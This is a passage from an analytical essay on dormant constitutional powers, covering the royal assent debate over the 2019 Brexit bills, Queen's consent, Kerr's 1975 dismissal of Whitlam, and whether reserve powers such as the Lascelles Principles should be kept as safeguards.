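The deeper disagreement was about what a general election is for. Craig (2019), in *Executive Versus Legislature in the UK*, contrasts representative government, in which voters choose members of Parliament who then control ministers, with responsible government, in which voters in effect choose a government that runs the country for as long as it has the confidence of the Commons. He thinks British elections do both. On the responsible view, members who disliked May's policy should have removed her through a vote of no confidence, which he calls the "big red button". Finnis argued that the Commons had deliberately left these ministers in office, and that neither side should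 be able to pursue a policy without the other's acquiescence. Elliott replied that governments usually get their way because they usually have a majority, not because a principle entitles them to.

Craig is right that the Commons could vote out the government, but in April 2019 that might have taken too long. By then the departure date had moved to 12 April, four days after the Cooper–Letwin bill passed. Under the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, a successful motion of no confidence would have begun a fortnight in which another government could form, with an election to follow if none did. A new prime minister might have taken over within four days, but members could hardly have relied on it. If the bill had failed, the country could have left the European Union before the Commons had replaced the government responsible.

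Elliott and Poole have the better argument, since it follows from the reason for having the advice rule. But the expectations that give a convention its force were divided on this point well before Brexit. Craig quotes Colin Munro's statement that "the Crown cannot refuse assent except on advice", and Adam Tomkins's view that a monarch clearly advised to refuse assent should do so. Twomey described something like this as the predominant academic view, though she also thought that a government defeated on an important bill might lose its right to be obeyed. Nick Barber had argued the opposite in 2013, that the monarch must assent whatever ministers say.

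The convention firmly barred a monarch from refusing assent because of a personal dislike of a bill, but it was much less settled whether the monarch could refuse on the government's advice. If ministers had advised refusal in 2019, palace officials could have found respectable authority for following that advice or for granting assent anyway.

### Keeping a bill from the monarch

A week after his article, Finnis (2019) changed his proposal in *Royal Assent – A Reply to Mark Elliott*, suggesting that ministers spare the Queen any conflicting advice by not sending her the bill. No rule sets how soon the Lord Chancellor must submit a bill for assent, so he could wait, perhaps until the session ended and the bill lapsed. Because the bill's whole purpose was to change a date, even a short delay would have had the same effect as a veto.

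The lawyer David Howarth objected that the Clerk of the Crown in Chancery, the official who does the work, acts here as an officer of the Crown and of Parliament, not as the government's servant. Finnis answered that the Lord Chancellor was still responsible for that work. Crampin, in *Precedent for Delaying Royal Assent*, then found an earlier attempt at the manoeuvre. In 1680 Charles II wanted to stop the repeal of an Elizabethan law against Puritans without openly refusing assent, so he had a clerk leave the bill off the list for assent, and it never became law. The Commons called this a "Great Violation of the Constitution of Parliaments", and a committee of the Lords questioned the clerks.

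Later authorities took from the affair a rule that nobody may withhold a passed bill from the monarch. Crampin notes that they describe this as a lack of power, whereas refusing assent is only the misuse of an existing power. If a minister tells the clerk to withhold a bill, the clerk can therefore answer that the minister has no authority to give the order. This protects Parliament against ministers better than any appeal to the Queen's conscience, because it gives a particular person a duty and a reason to carry it out, although the clerk in 1680 did as he was told.

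### Whether the power passed to ministers

If Munro's formulation is right, the veto survived after 1708, but control of it passed from the monarch to ministers. Some of the evidence comes from outside Britain. Craig reports Twomey's finding that monarchs "frequently and recently" refused bills from colonial legislatures on ministers' advice. As late as 1980, the British government prepared to advise Elizabeth II to refuse a bill from New South Wales, whose government let the bill lapse to avoid a formal refusal. The long disuse was therefore limited to bills from Westminster, while officials in London kept the refusal procedure in working order for bills from other legislatures.

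For a republican, moving the power to refuse assent from the monarch to ministers would be a limited improvement, since voters can at least remove ministers. A government without a majority on a bill could still have stopped what a majority in both Houses wanted. Elliott complained that Parliament would then be "little more than a rubber-stamp that the Executive tolerates". Henry Parker wrote something very close to this about the king's negative voice in 1642.

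The courts might have intervened if ministers had advised the Queen to refuse assent. After the Supreme Court ruled in September 2019 that Johnson's advice to prorogue Parliament was unlawful, an article for the Judicial Power Project considered whether advice to refuse assent would also be unlawful, since it too would frustrate Parliament. One obstacle is the Bill of Rights of 1689, which stops courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament and so may put assent beyond their reach if it is part of law-making. Twomey points out that this argument would defeat the ministers who relied on it, because the executive has no business advising on a legislative act. If assent is instead an executive act, the courts may be able to review it.

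No court has had to decide whether a government can ask for assent to be refused. Elliott's side can fairly say that both bills received assent, and that each such case makes a ministerial veto harder to defend next time. Craig's side can reply that a government that never asked for a refusal set no precedent on whether it could.

### Whether disuse can end a prerogative

Evans considers the royal veto "definitely a dead letter" and thinks that even Balfour would struggle to defend it after another century of disuse. This is a reasonable description of politics, but English law has no general rule that a power lapses because nobody uses it. In the *Burmah Oil* case of 1964, about compensation for oil installations that British forces had destroyed in wartime, the judge Lord Reid called the prerogative a relic of a past age but "not lost by disuse".

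Courts have taken the same approach to other old parts of the law. In 1818 a man accused of murder, Abraham Thornton, claimed the medieval right to settle the case by combat with his accuser. The judges held that the right still existed. The accuser declined to fight, Thornton went free, and Parliament abolished trial by battle the following year. In 1954 the High Court of Chivalry, which hears disputes about coats of arms, sat for the first time since 1737 and found that it still had jurisdiction. (Scots law is different, and allows an Act of the old Scottish Parliament to lapse through long neglect.)

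The nearest thing to a counter-example is a decision by politicians. In 1856 Queen Victoria, on ministers' advice, made the judge James Parke a peer for life only, so that he could strengthen the House of Lords as a court without founding a hereditary line. The Lords refused to let him take his seat, partly because the Crown had not given anyone a seat in this way for some four hundred years. The government gave in and made him a hereditary peer. Disuse mattered in this case because the Lords, whose cooperation the Crown needed, chose to treat it as an objection.

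A refusal of assent would more likely end up in court, where judges would have to decide whether the bill had become law. The blog Head of Legal agrees with the Canadian judges of 1981 that a refusal would be legally effective, and Ekins adds that ministers could lawfully advise the monarch to refuse. Three hundred years of assent have made a refusal shocking but have not changed the legal effect it had in 1708.

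### Bills that never reach the monarch

Governments also block bills in ways that do not involve the monarch. Evans thinks the real executive veto in Britain is the rule of Crown initiative, under which the Commons cannot approve new spending unless a minister proposes it. A private member's bill that would cost a significant amount cannot complete its committee stage until the government moves a financial resolution, which the government can decline to do. Governments have used this power to stop bills that had passed their second reading, including one for a referendum on membership of the European Union (283 votes to none), one to reverse most of a cut in housing benefit (306 to 231), and one to keep the Commons at 650 members (229 to 44). The government could not block the two Brexit bills this way because they did not require significant spending.

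King's consent, called Queen's consent under Elizabeth II, does involve the palace. It is separate from royal assent and comes earlier. If a bill would affect the prerogative, or the Crown's property or private interests, each House expects a minister to report that the monarch consents to Parliament debating and passing it. Policy Exchange's *Prorogation after the Northern Ireland (Executive Formation etc) Act 2019* (2019) observes that a bill to restrict the power to prorogue would need this consent.

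The question of whether a bill needed the Queen's consent came up twice in 2019, because seeking a delay to Brexit arguably meant using the prerogative to conduct foreign relations. According to Twomey, Craig thought the argument for requiring consent was stronger for the September bill, which could oblige the prime minister to agree to a delay as well as ask for one. The Speaker, John Bercow, ruled that neither bill needed consent. Nobody could appeal to a court, because consent is purely a matter of the Houses' own procedure and official guidance treats it as irrelevant once a bill has become law.

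Evans calls the practice a courtesy. In his account, ministers are "only the postmen" between Westminster and the palace, and if they delayed, Parliament could ask the monarch directly or drop the requirement. A determined majority could do this, but a lone member with a bill could not. In 1999 the Labour member Tam Dalyell proposed to transfer the power to authorise air strikes on Iraq from the Crown to Parliament. On ministers' advice the Queen withheld her consent, and the bill went no further. The government had used the monarch's formal power to stop a bill about the government's own powers, and because the bill never came up for assent, it did not break the run of bills receiving assent.

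*The Impact of Queen's and Prince's Consent on the Legislative Process*, a Commons committee report from 2014, found no evidence that consent had led anyone to alter a bill, though it recognised that such an obscure procedure was bound to arouse suspicion. In 2021 the Guardian published evidence against this finding from the National Archives. When the government was planning a law in 1973 to reveal who really owned shares in companies, the Queen's private solicitor objected to officials that it would expose her holdings. Ministers agreed to a clause that could exempt heads of state, and a version of that clause became law in 1976. The newspaper also counted more than a thousand bills that had gone through the consent procedure during her reign.

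Buckingham Palace replied that the monarch's role was purely formal, that she always gave consent when the government asked for it, and that she had never blocked a law. All of this could be true of the 1973 episode, because ministers changed the bill after a private request and she did not need to block it. This resembles the example at the end of the previous section, in which an imaginary king's private hint leads a prime minister to rewrite a bill.

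The letters cannot show how much the consent procedure influenced ministers in 1973. Companies and charities also persuade ministers to amend bills, though they have no veto. The ministers may have been protecting themselves from embarrassment, or doing a favour for someone they respected. But a company usually has to find out that a bill threatens it and then get someone in government to listen. The palace learns of such bills because ministers have to ask for its agreement, and it can object before Parliament has seen the text.

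## The dismissal of the Australian government in 1975

In October 1975 the Australian Senate held up the government's supply of money to force an election. On 11 November the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, ended the deadlock by dismissing the prime minister, Gough Whitlam, who still had a majority in the lower house, the House of Representatives. No governor-general had dismissed a prime minister before, though the Constitution had been in force since 1901.

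### From the Senate vacancies to the December election

Whitlam's Labor Party came to power in December 1972 after 23 years in opposition and won again in May 1974. It never controlled the Senate, in which every state has the same number of seats. After the 1974 election, Labor and the opposing coalition of the Liberal and Country parties had 29 senators each, according to the Museum of Australian Democracy's *'We've been sacked'*.

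When a senator died or resigned, the senator's state chose a replacement, by convention from the same party. In 1975 New South Wales and Queensland, which Labor's opponents governed, each filled a vacant Labor seat with someone from outside the party. Madden and Laing (2025), in *The dismissal*, a short history for Parliament, count these appointments among the causes of the crisis. By the middle of the year the opposition could hold up any bill, but it would have lost the vote if one of its senators had defected.

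Section 53 of the Constitution bars the Senate from introducing or amending the main money bills, but not from rejecting them. On 20 September Kerr wrote to Sir Martin Charteris, the Queen's private secretary, that lawyers had always thought the Senate could reject supply. He added that there was a convention against doing so, "always observed until now".

That convention was weaker than Kerr's phrase suggests. In the speech *50th Anniversary of the Dismissal*, the Liberal member of Parliament Leeser (2025) counts 170 attempts by Labor senators to use the same tactic between 1950 and 1970. In 1970 Whitlam said Labor's purpose was to destroy the budget and "to destroy the Government which has sponsored it". Labor lost those votes, so the Senate had kept granting supply partly because the senators who wanted to stop it were outnumbered. Jennings's test depends on whether the people concerned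 thought a rule bound them, and in 1970 Whitlam evidently did not.

Malcolm Fraser, who had led the opposition since March 1975, argued that scandals had made the government unfit to continue. The worst was the "loans affair", an attempt to borrow $4 billion abroad, partly through a commodities trader whom officials had repeatedly warned Whitlam against. On 15 October Fraser announced that the Senate would delay the budget bills until Whitlam agreed to a House election. The Senate put off the vote each time the House sent the bills back, but never voted them down. Whitlam answered that a government with a majority in the House had a right to govern.

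On 3 November Fraser offered to wait for a House election until it could be held with the next half-Senate election, which could be as late as the middle of 1976. Three days later Kerr reported to the palace that Whitlam had rejected the idea and had said that there would be a House election only if Kerr dismissed him.

The government planned to manage without supply by giving public servants and contractors certificates for what it owed them, and banks would lend them money against the certificates. Kerr thought the scheme messy and incomplete. He expected the existing money to pay most public servants until the end of November, and that they would first miss a payday on 11 December. The last practical date for an election before Christmas was 13 December.

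On the morning of 11 November Kerr telephoned Fraser and, by Fraser's account, asked whether he could guarantee supply as a caretaker prime minister. At about one o'clock Whitlam arrived at Government House to recommend an election for half of the Senate. Kerr handed him a letter ending his appointment. Kerr wrote to the palace that day that Whitlam had replied, "I shall have to get in touch with the Palace immediately". Kerr told him this would be useless, because he was no longer prime minister.

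Kerr then swore in Fraser, who had been waiting in a nearby room, and the Senate passed supply that afternoon. The House voted no confidence in Fraser and called for Whitlam's return. By the time the Speaker, Gordon Scholes, brought Kerr this message, Kerr had dissolved both Houses on Fraser's advice. The Constitution allowed Kerr to dissolve the Senate as well as the House because Fraser's side had twice blocked each of 21 government bills there.

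On 13 December the coalition won 91 of the 127 seats in the House and a majority in the Senate.

### Whether the power to dismiss was still alive

The legal power was not much in doubt. Under section 64 of the Constitution, ministers hold office "during the pleasure of the Governor-General", and Kerr cited that section in his letter to Whitlam. Unlike the British veto, this was not strictly a prerogative power, because a written law granted it. But the Constitution does not say when a governor-general may use it, and does not mention a prime minister. Lawyers disagreed about whether he could use it to force an election by dismissing a prime minister who had the confidence of the House.

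The nearest Australian precedent was 43 years old. In 1932 Jack Lang, the Labor premier of New South Wales, told his officials to keep state revenue from the federal government, which was trying to recover the state's debts. The governor, Sir Philip Game, thought the order illegal. He asked Lang to withdraw it or resign, and dismissed him when he would do neither. The case showed that a governor could dismiss a premier who had a majority and that the dismissal would take effect. It was less helpful as a precedent for dismissing a government that could not get supply, because Game acted on his belief that Lang was breaking the law. Whitlam's ministers believed their bank scheme was legal, and a court could have decided whether they were right.

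Kerr was a law student in Sydney when Game acted, as David Solomon, one of Whitlam's press secretaries, recalls in *The Palace Letters show that the Palace effectively encouraged John Kerr* (2020), an article for Pearls and Irritations. Kerr's mentor was H. V. Evatt, a High Court judge who published a book on these powers in 1936. Evatt doubted that anyone could say with confidence when a governor might use them, and wanted the law to define them. Kerr thought he understood the subject well, and doubt that might restrain a cautious governor also leaves a bolder one free to trust his own judgement.

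In 1975 he had several legal opinions to choose from.

| Adviser | Advice on dismissing Whitlam |
|---|---|
| Bob Ellicott, an opposition member and former solicitor-general | Kerr had a duty to act as soon as the Senate denied supply |
| Sir Maurice Byers, the solicitor-general, in a draft | The reserve power existed, but there was "grave doubt" that it still covered forcing an election |
| Sir Garfield Barwick, chief justice of the High Court | Kerr had authority to dismiss a prime minister who could not obtain supply |
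| Sir Anthony Mason, another High Court judge | Kerr could do it, but should warn Whitlam first |

Byers based his doubt on how rarely anyone had used the power. This argument from disuse came from the government's own lawyer, but it had no effect on Kerr. When Kerr asked for the opinion in October, he told the palace that the government's law officers might conclude that nothing of substance was left in the reserve powers, and that in an extreme crisis he would not necessarily accept that conclusion. The attorney-general brought him the draft on 6 November, with Byers's signature crossed out to show that it was not final.

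The historian Jenny Hocking writes in *A calculated plot, an ambush, a coup* (2025), published in Pearls and Irritations, that the power had gone unused in England for nearly 200 years. The gap was 141 years if counted from 1834, when William IV dismissed a government.

Barwick had been a minister in an earlier Liberal government. He gave Kerr his written opinion on 10 November, and Kerr published it after the draft by Byers leaked. The National Archives of Australia records that Kerr later said this advice was a major factor in his decision. Kerr's letter of 11 November makes that hard to believe, since he told the palace that he had "already made up" his mind when he consulted the chief justice. Barwick supported a decision Kerr had already made, much as Ekins, Finnis and Craig might have done for a British government that wanted a refusal of assent in 2019. When respected lawyers disagree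 about whether a power survives, its holder can usually find one who thinks it does.

### The palace letters

Kerr wrote to the palace often, and Charteris replied for the Queen. The National Archives kept the letters closed, and Hocking sued for access in 2016. She won in the High Court in May 2020, and the archives published the 212 letters that July.

In the best-known letter, dated 4 November 1975, Charteris disagreed with people who thought that the Crown's powers over dissolution had lapsed through disuse. He wrote that the powers existed, and that they were valuable because their existence "affects the situation and the way people think and act" even if nobody uses them.

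News reports such as Daventry's *Australian governor who removed PM in 1975 assured of his powers* presented the letter as assuring Kerr that he could remove a prime minister, but Charteris mentioned only dissolving Parliament and refusing to dissolve it. The difference is small in practice, because a governor-general who wanted an election that the prime minister opposed would first have to replace the prime minister with one who would advise it.

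The rest of the letter is more cautious. Charteris told Kerr to use the powers only "at the very end", when he demonstrably had no other course, and agreed with him that the crisis was still political and not yet constitutional. He thought that Fraser might look for a way to retreat if public opinion kept moving against him. Hocking calls the letter "quite improper" advice, but omits these warnings when she quotes it. Derek McDougall, a political scientist writing in The Round Table, a journal of Commonwealth affairs, thinks nearly the opposite: that Charteris advised patience and Kerr acted too early to have followed that advice. Solomon's reading seems fairest to both the letter and Kerr. On that reading, Kerr did not need the palace to tell him that he had the power, but its sympathy made him more determined to use it.

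The private letters are also a useful check on what Kerr said in public. An extract in The Conversation from one of Hocking's books quotes Kerr as saying he did his "very best" to keep his exchanges with Charteris out of his memoirs.

Charteris's theory that a dormant power works by influencing people resembles Lord Armstrong's view of the power to dismiss a British prime minister. In Australia the power did not influence Whitlam, the person who most needed to take account of it. He had chosen Kerr as governor-general and thought he knew him. According to Kerr's memoirs, which Solomon quotes, Whitlam once told Kerr that he was "not ruthless enough" to have become prime minister. Kerr wrote in his letter of 20 November that Whitlam had made a fundamental mistake in believing that the governor-general would do whatever he advised, but Kerr had not corrected him.

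Whitlam misjudged how likely Kerr was to dismiss him, even though he had good reason to estimate this accurately and had better information about Kerr's character than most people have about a ruler's. His mistake shows the risk of judging a power by how likely it is to be used.

According to the letter of 20 November, Fraser also warned Kerr that the last moment for using the reserve power was approaching, that the power would be "destroyed forever" if Kerr let it pass, and that Fraser would be obliged to say so in public. Kerr heard an element of threat in this. Someone who believes that a power lapses through disuse, and who wants to preserve it for his successors, has a reason to use it on the next plausible occasion. Byers meant his argument to show that Kerr should leave the power alone, but it could thus be turned into a reason for using the power before it was too late.

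### Why Kerr gave no warning

A prime minister could have a governor-general removed by advising the Queen to end his appointment. This was the main sanction against a governor-general who exceeded his role, and in 1975 it made Kerr keep his plans to himself.

Kerr had raised the possibility that Whitlam would advise the Queen to dismiss him with Prince Charles in September, when both were in Papua New Guinea for its independence celebrations. Charteris replied on 2 October that the Queen would take such advice "most unkindly" and that there would be considerable "comings and goings", but that she would ultimately have "no option but to follow the advice of her Prime Minister".

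At a state dinner in October, Whitlam remarked in front of Kerr that the crisis might come down to who got to the palace first. Kerr wrote that Whitlam said such things several times, sometimes jokingly, and that he himself took them seriously. Kerr also noticed that he had the advantage, because he could dismiss Whitlam at once by himself, while Whitlam had to go through the Queen to have him removed.

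In his explanation of 20 November, Kerr considered what would have happened if he had given Whitlam a day's notice. Whitlam could have used the day to ask the Queen to remove Kerr. Each man would then have been trying to dismiss the other, which Kerr called "an impossible position for The Queen". If Whitlam had succeeded, a new Governor-General would have faced the same prime minister and the same problem. Kerr said that he could not take the risk "for the sake of the Monarchy". He may also have wanted to keep his job, which would have been another reason to say nothing.

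A small calculation shows how the threat worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Kerr valued an election called by Whitlam at 100, an election after a dismissal at 60, and his own removal with no election at 0. Dismissing Whitlam without notice gives him 60 for certain. If he gives notice, let *c* be the chance that Whitlam agrees to an election and *r* the chance that Whitlam has him removed first. Otherwise he dismisses Whitlam as planned. Giving notice is then worth

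100*c* + 60(1 − *c* − *r*),

which is more than 60 only if *c* is more than one and a half times *r*. With a 10% chance of removal, Kerr would need a better than 15% chance that Whitlam would back down. Kerr thought Whitlam's refusal absolutely irreversible, so he put *c* close to zero, and in that case even a slight risk of removal is a reason for silence.

The imaginary queen deciding whether to refuse a bill was more likely to hold back if she expected resistance, because she would meet it after refusing. For Kerr, by contrast, a greater chance of removal was a stronger reason to act first, because he was in danger only until he dismissed Whitlam. After that, Whitlam no longer had standing to advise the Queen to remove him. When Whitlam telephoned Charteris that afternoon, at 4.15 a.m. London time, he said he was speaking as a "private citizen" and did not ask for an approach to the Queen.

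The threat of recall therefore failed, when it was needed, the test of whether a limit would hold if the holder of the power changed his mind. It could deter a governor-general from announcing that he was considering dismissing the government, but not from dismissing it quickly.

Secrecy also protected the plan from other people. Labor senators, who did not know of the dismissal, passed supply on the afternoon of 11 November. McDougall points out that they could have delayed it and left Fraser with Whitlam's problem. The Queen did not know either, and on 17 November Charteris praised Kerr for acting "with perfect constitutional propriety" in not telling her. When Scholes protested to the Queen that Fraser had no majority, Charteris replied that it would not be proper for her to intervene in matters the Constitution placed within the governor-general's jurisdiction.

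The contrast with 1932 supports this account. Game put his demand to Lang in writing and waited for an answer. A state premier could not have a governor removed so easily, because British ministers then advised the King about state governors. Game could therefore give warning at less risk to his position, and Lang had a chance to withdraw his order. Game and Kerr also differed in temperament, so one comparison can't prove that security of tenure explains why they acted differently, but the contrast is what one would expect if it does.

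Kerr may have exaggerated the risk that Whitlam would have him dismissed. Solomon asks whether Kerr could still have dismissed Whitlam during the "comings and goings", and nothing in Charteris's letter suggests that he could not. The Nightly's *Gough Whitlam* reports a claim by Paul Keating, a minister in Whitlam's government, that he told Whitlam to go directly to the Queen to have Kerr sacked. Whitlam did not do so in time, if he ever meant to. Anthony Albanese, the Labor prime minister, argues in *50th anniversary of The Dismissal* (2025) that the opposition cultivated Kerr's "paranoia" about being dismissed. But the letters show that Kerr had the risk in mind weeks before he dismissed Whitlam, so he did not invent it afterwards as an excuse.

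Kerr may have been more seriously wrong about *c*. A prime minister who knows he will otherwise lose office has a strong reason to call the election himself and fight it with the advantages of incumbency. After a talk with Whitlam in September, Kerr understood that Whitlam might "ultimately" advise an election, though Whitlam did not say he would. A warning would have tested this. It would also have given the power the influence that Charteris considered its whole value, and might have made using it unnecessary.

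### The case for Kerr and the case against

Kerr's defenders start from the rule of responsible government that a prime minister needs supply as well as the confidence of the lower house. Bagaric, a law professor who defends Kerr, quotes his public statement of reasons, in which Kerr said that a prime minister without supply "must either advise a general election or resign". Whitlam would do neither. Monash Lens' *Whitlam dismissal 50 years on* cites research by Anne Twomey, who found only one government in the Westminster tradition that lasted for any significant period without supply, in the Australian colony of Victoria in 1865.

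The calendar also supports Kerr's decision to act when he did. If he had waited for the money to run out, the last date for an election before Christmas would have passed, and public servants could have gone unpaid well into the new year. The election he obtained took place two days after the payday they would have missed.

Whitlam had some hope of breaking the deadlock with an election for half of the Senate. Leeser adds that this would have solved nothing because the new senators could not have taken their seats until July 1976, but that was not true of all of them. Parliament had recently created four Senate seats for the two mainland territories, and the winners of those could have sat at once, as could the people elected to the two irregularly filled places. Still, Whitlam had no guarantee of supply during the campaign, and hostile state governments might have refused to cooperate in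 holding the vote.

Critics reply that Kerr should have given the politicians more time. The Senate had only deferred the bills, and in late October Fraser expected the next opinion poll to show a swing against him. His offer of 3 November may have been a first move towards backing down. McDougall compares the deadlock to a shutdown of the United States government, in which unpaid staff and suspended services put pressure on both sides to compromise. Australians might have found such disruption hard to accept, even for the sake of a settlement, but nobody had yet missed a payday when Kerr dismissed the government on 11 November.

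It is harder to answer the critics' objection that Kerr removed one prime minister because he lacked supply, then kept another in office who had lost a vote of confidence that afternoon. Hocking and Matt Harvey call this a "double dismissal", first of the government and then of the House that tried to restore it. Kerr told the palace that he had to resolve the deadlock, and that the House's confidence in Whitlam was part of it. Fraser had also accepted office only as a caretaker until the election. This defence is reasonable if the election was necessary, but the Senate had passed supply before the House voted, so the reason for removing Whitlam had gone.

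Critics also question whether Kerr dealt fairly with Whitlam. Bagehot held that a monarch has the right to be consulted, to encourage and to warn, and these critics think a governor-general who may warn should do so before dismissing anyone. Peter O'Brien, in The Spectator Australia's *Come back, John Kerr* (2025), answers that Kerr's request for a legal opinion on Ellicott's memorandum was a tacit warning. Leeser thinks Whitlam's talk about the palace shows he knew the danger, and that he could still have agreed to an election when the two men met. Kerr's own letters count against both arguments. When Whitlam mentioned that Kerr could "do a Sir Philip Game", Kerr made no comment, and he had signed the dismissal before Whitlam could say anything about an election.

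Kerr's supporters thus have a good case that the country needed an election, and a fair case that it needed one before Christmas. Their case for the way he brought it about is much weaker, and they would probably see this more clearly if a governor-general had treated Fraser the same way.

### What the election result shows

Leeser calls the result "a resounding endorsement" of Kerr's decision. The coalition won nearly 56% of the vote after preferences, and Whitlam had made the dismissal the central theme of his campaign. Kerr had also taken a risk, since he thought Whitlam might well win and accepted that a re-elected prime minister would have advice to give the Queen about him. In a letter that the National Archives of Australia indexes under 24 November, he asked the palace whether he should resign if Whitlam won.

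The election result shows that the dismissal did not outrage most voters enough to make them support Labor, but not that they approved of it. Kerr told the palace on 28 November that Whitlam was concentrating on the constitution and Fraser on the economy. Labor had lost the safe seat of Bass in a by-election in June, months before supply became an issue, and inflation and unemployment were high. A voter could think both that Kerr had behaved badly and that the government deserved to lose. An unnamed politician told Charteris on the day of the dismissal that it is never possible to fight an election on one issue.

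An election held after a dismissal also can't show whether the dismissal was necessary. Whitlam would probably have lost even if he had been warned and had called an election himself in November. And if Fraser's victory made the dismissal legitimate, a defeat would have made it illegitimate, so nobody, including Kerr, could have known on 11 November whether he was entitled to dismiss Whitlam.

The election also matters to people who care about control over power, because Kerr did not keep the power he took from Whitlam, and voters decided within five weeks who would govern. A royal refusal of assent would not automatically lead to such a vote. But the voters in 1975 could choose only between parties, and could remove Kerr only by electing Whitlam.

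### What happened to Kerr and his power

Kerr stayed in office after the election, with encouragement from the palace. Charteris had told him that people could only see a resignation as an admission that he had acted wrongly. He faced hostile demonstrations, and someone had sent letter bombs within days of the dismissal. On 14 July 1977 the government announced his retirement, and *Kerr's Retirement in London (Palace Letters)* records his satisfaction with the office, secretary and transport he would have there. Nobody removed him or took him to court. The penalty for using the power was mostly that about half the country disliked him, as Whitlam had predicted when he compared Kerr to Game.

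Australians changed the rule on Senate vacancies in a 1977 referendum, so that a replacement must come from the same party as the departing senator. That made it harder for a state government to give an opposition the votes to block supply, but nobody changed the powers that the opposition and Kerr had used. A Labor committee recommended curbing the governor-general's powers that same year, according to an index to the letters in the National Archives of Australia's *The Governor-General's periodic confidential reports to The Queen* (2020). However, the Parliamentary Education Office's *Could the dismissal occur again or have changes been made* confirms that the Constitution still allows a dismissal like Whitlam's.

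In October 2025 Hocking published findings from the papers of Jules Léger, Canada's governor-general at the time of the dismissal, in *Whitlam dismissal secrets unearthed from the archives of the Canadian governor-general*, which Pearls and Irritations reprinted. After a meeting with Kerr in 1977, Léger compared a governor-general to a bee, which can sting only once and then dies. He also noted that the Queen had told him the palace had intervened to persuade Kerr to resign. When they met again in 1979, Léger found Kerr less sure of himself, and Kerr said that the Queen had approved of his position.

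Hocking treats this last remark as a major revelation. But it is Léger's note of Kerr's account of the Queen's opinion, and Kerr had spent four years defending himself. The remark fits Charteris's friendly letters, but it is not evidence that the Queen approved of the dismissal before Kerr acted. Léger's image of the bee may be more useful. If a governor-general who dismisses a government can expect to lose office afterwards, that is a real deterrent, though a weaker one for someone who is near retirement or believes the country is in danger. More than a thousand files on the dismissal were still closed when Hocking wrote.

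The two sides had not moved much closer by the anniversary in November 2025. Albanese called the dismissal a "partisan political ambush" with no legitimate pretext, and O'Brien said that he would refuse assent to a bill recognising Aboriginal rights if he were governor-general. The serving Governor-General, Sam Mostyn, said that she could not imagine a modern prime minister being "surprised or blindsided" as Whitlam was, and told an interviewer that she "would not act in that way". She declined to rule out another dismissal, saying only that the country would not find itself in that position (quoted in Region, 2025).

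Her promise to warn is public, so breaking it would embarrass her. But it does not bind the next governor-general, and it leaves in place the incentive to act first that existed in 1975. A prime minister can still advise the King to remove a governor-general, who can still dismiss the prime minister before that advice is given.

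## Whether a dormant power should be kept as a safeguard or abolished

Some people who think Kerr behaved badly in 1975 would still leave a monarch or governor-general with the power to dismiss a prime minister. They point out that the elected house is the main check on a prime minister, who can sometimes use the Crown's other powers to stop the house from sitting.

### The case for a guardian

The House of Commons can vote a government out only while it is sitting. A prime minister who expects to lose the vote can advise the monarch to prorogue or dissolve Parliament. If the monarch must always agree, the prime minister can prevent the vote. A prime minister who had just lost an election could even ask for another one. A monarch who may refuse can prevent this without taking over the government, because refusing only leaves the Commons sitting and free to decide.

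Twomey concludes that the best way to settle disputes about reserve powers is to apply fundamental constitutional principles. On this approach, the holder of a reserve power may use it to protect a principle such as responsible government when nobody else can, but not to get a policy she prefers.

Jennings applied similar reasoning to royal assent. He thought a monarch would be justified in refusing a bill that subverted the democratic basis of the constitution, for example by needlessly prolonging Parliament's term or by redrawing constituencies to favour one party. Twomey cites him alongside Geoffrey Marshall and Rodney Brazier, who discuss the same exception. The monarch's duty to sign every bill depends on Parliament's claim to represent the voters, and a Parliament that abolished elections would give up that claim.

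The exception would be hard to apply, because a bill to postpone an election can be a sensible wartime measure or the start of a dictatorship, and the monarch would have to tell which. Parliament extended its own life during both world wars, so the Commons elected in December 1910 sat until 1918 and the one elected in 1935 sat until 1945. The monarch signed each extension, and few people now object. The monarch would also not be the only safeguard, since under the Parliament Act 1911 the House of Lords can still block a bill that prolongs Parliament beyond five years, though it can only delay one that rigs constituencies.

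A power of refusal can also guard against legislative mistakes. In 1922 Nova Scotia's legislature mistakenly passed one Act requiring drivers to overtake on the left and another requiring them to overtake on the right. The province asked Canada's federal government to annul both, and it did. Twomey thinks withholding assent might be worth considering if a faulty Act would do harm before Parliament could amend it.

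### The Lascelles Principles

In February 1950 Labour won a general election with a majority of only five, and people wondered whether George VI would have to grant the prime minister, Clement Attlee, another election if he asked for one. The King's private secretary, Sir Alan Lascelles, gave an answer in a letter to The Times, which he signed "Senex", Latin for "old man". He wrote that a prime minister may ask for a dissolution but not demand one. No wise monarch would refuse, however, unless satisfied that

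- the existing Parliament was still "vital, viable, and capable of doing its job";
- an election would harm the national economy; and
- another prime minister could govern for a reasonable period with a working majority.

These conditions, now called the Lascelles Principles, make a refusal easier to predict, but the monarch alone decides whether they are met and must forecast events to do so. Lascelles gave two examples. In 1939 South Africa's governor-general refused an election to a prime minister who had lost a vote on staying neutral in the war, and Jan Smuts formed a government that lasted. In 1926 Canada's governor-general, Lord Byng, refused an election to Mackenzie King because he believed that Arthur Meighen could govern. Meighen's government lost a vote within days, Byng gave him the election he had denied King, and King won it. Lascelles admitted that in Canada the third condition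 had proved "illusory".

The historian Peter Hennessy reported in 1994 that the Cabinet Office had dropped the economic condition from its internal guidance. A courtier writing under a false name had set out the rule and officials had later changed it, both without a vote in Parliament.

### A warning in private

A dormant power can work without a refusal, as it did when Australia's governor-general, Sir Peter Cosgrove, warned Malcolm Turnbull about prorogation. In late 2017 Turnbull's government had temporarily lost its majority in the House of Representatives because of disputes over dual citizenship. Prorogation would have protected the government from losing a vote, so this is the kind of case that defenders of reserve powers have in mind.

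It would be misleading to call the power unused, even though a list of refusals would omit this episode. Cosgrove used his discretion over prorogation by warning Turnbull, without signing or refusing anything. Pettit counts a credible threat as interference because it changes a person's options. Turnbull could previously ask for prorogation and hope for the customary approval, but after the warning he could ask only at the risk of a public refusal.

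If Turnbull had instead dropped the idea because he guessed what Cosgrove would think, the power would have affected him without Cosgrove using it, as Charteris and Lord Armstrong believed such powers do. Another prime minister might never think of proroguing. All three cases leave the same public record, so we can learn little from the many years without a refusal about how often monarchs and governors-general have issued warnings.

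Unlike what Kerr did, a private warning lets the prime minister change course without humiliation, and nobody loses office. But the public may learn of it only years later, if at all, and so can't judge whether it was justified. Members of Parliament may not know that someone has protected their right to vote, or has pressured an elected government for a bad reason.

### The guardian's judgement

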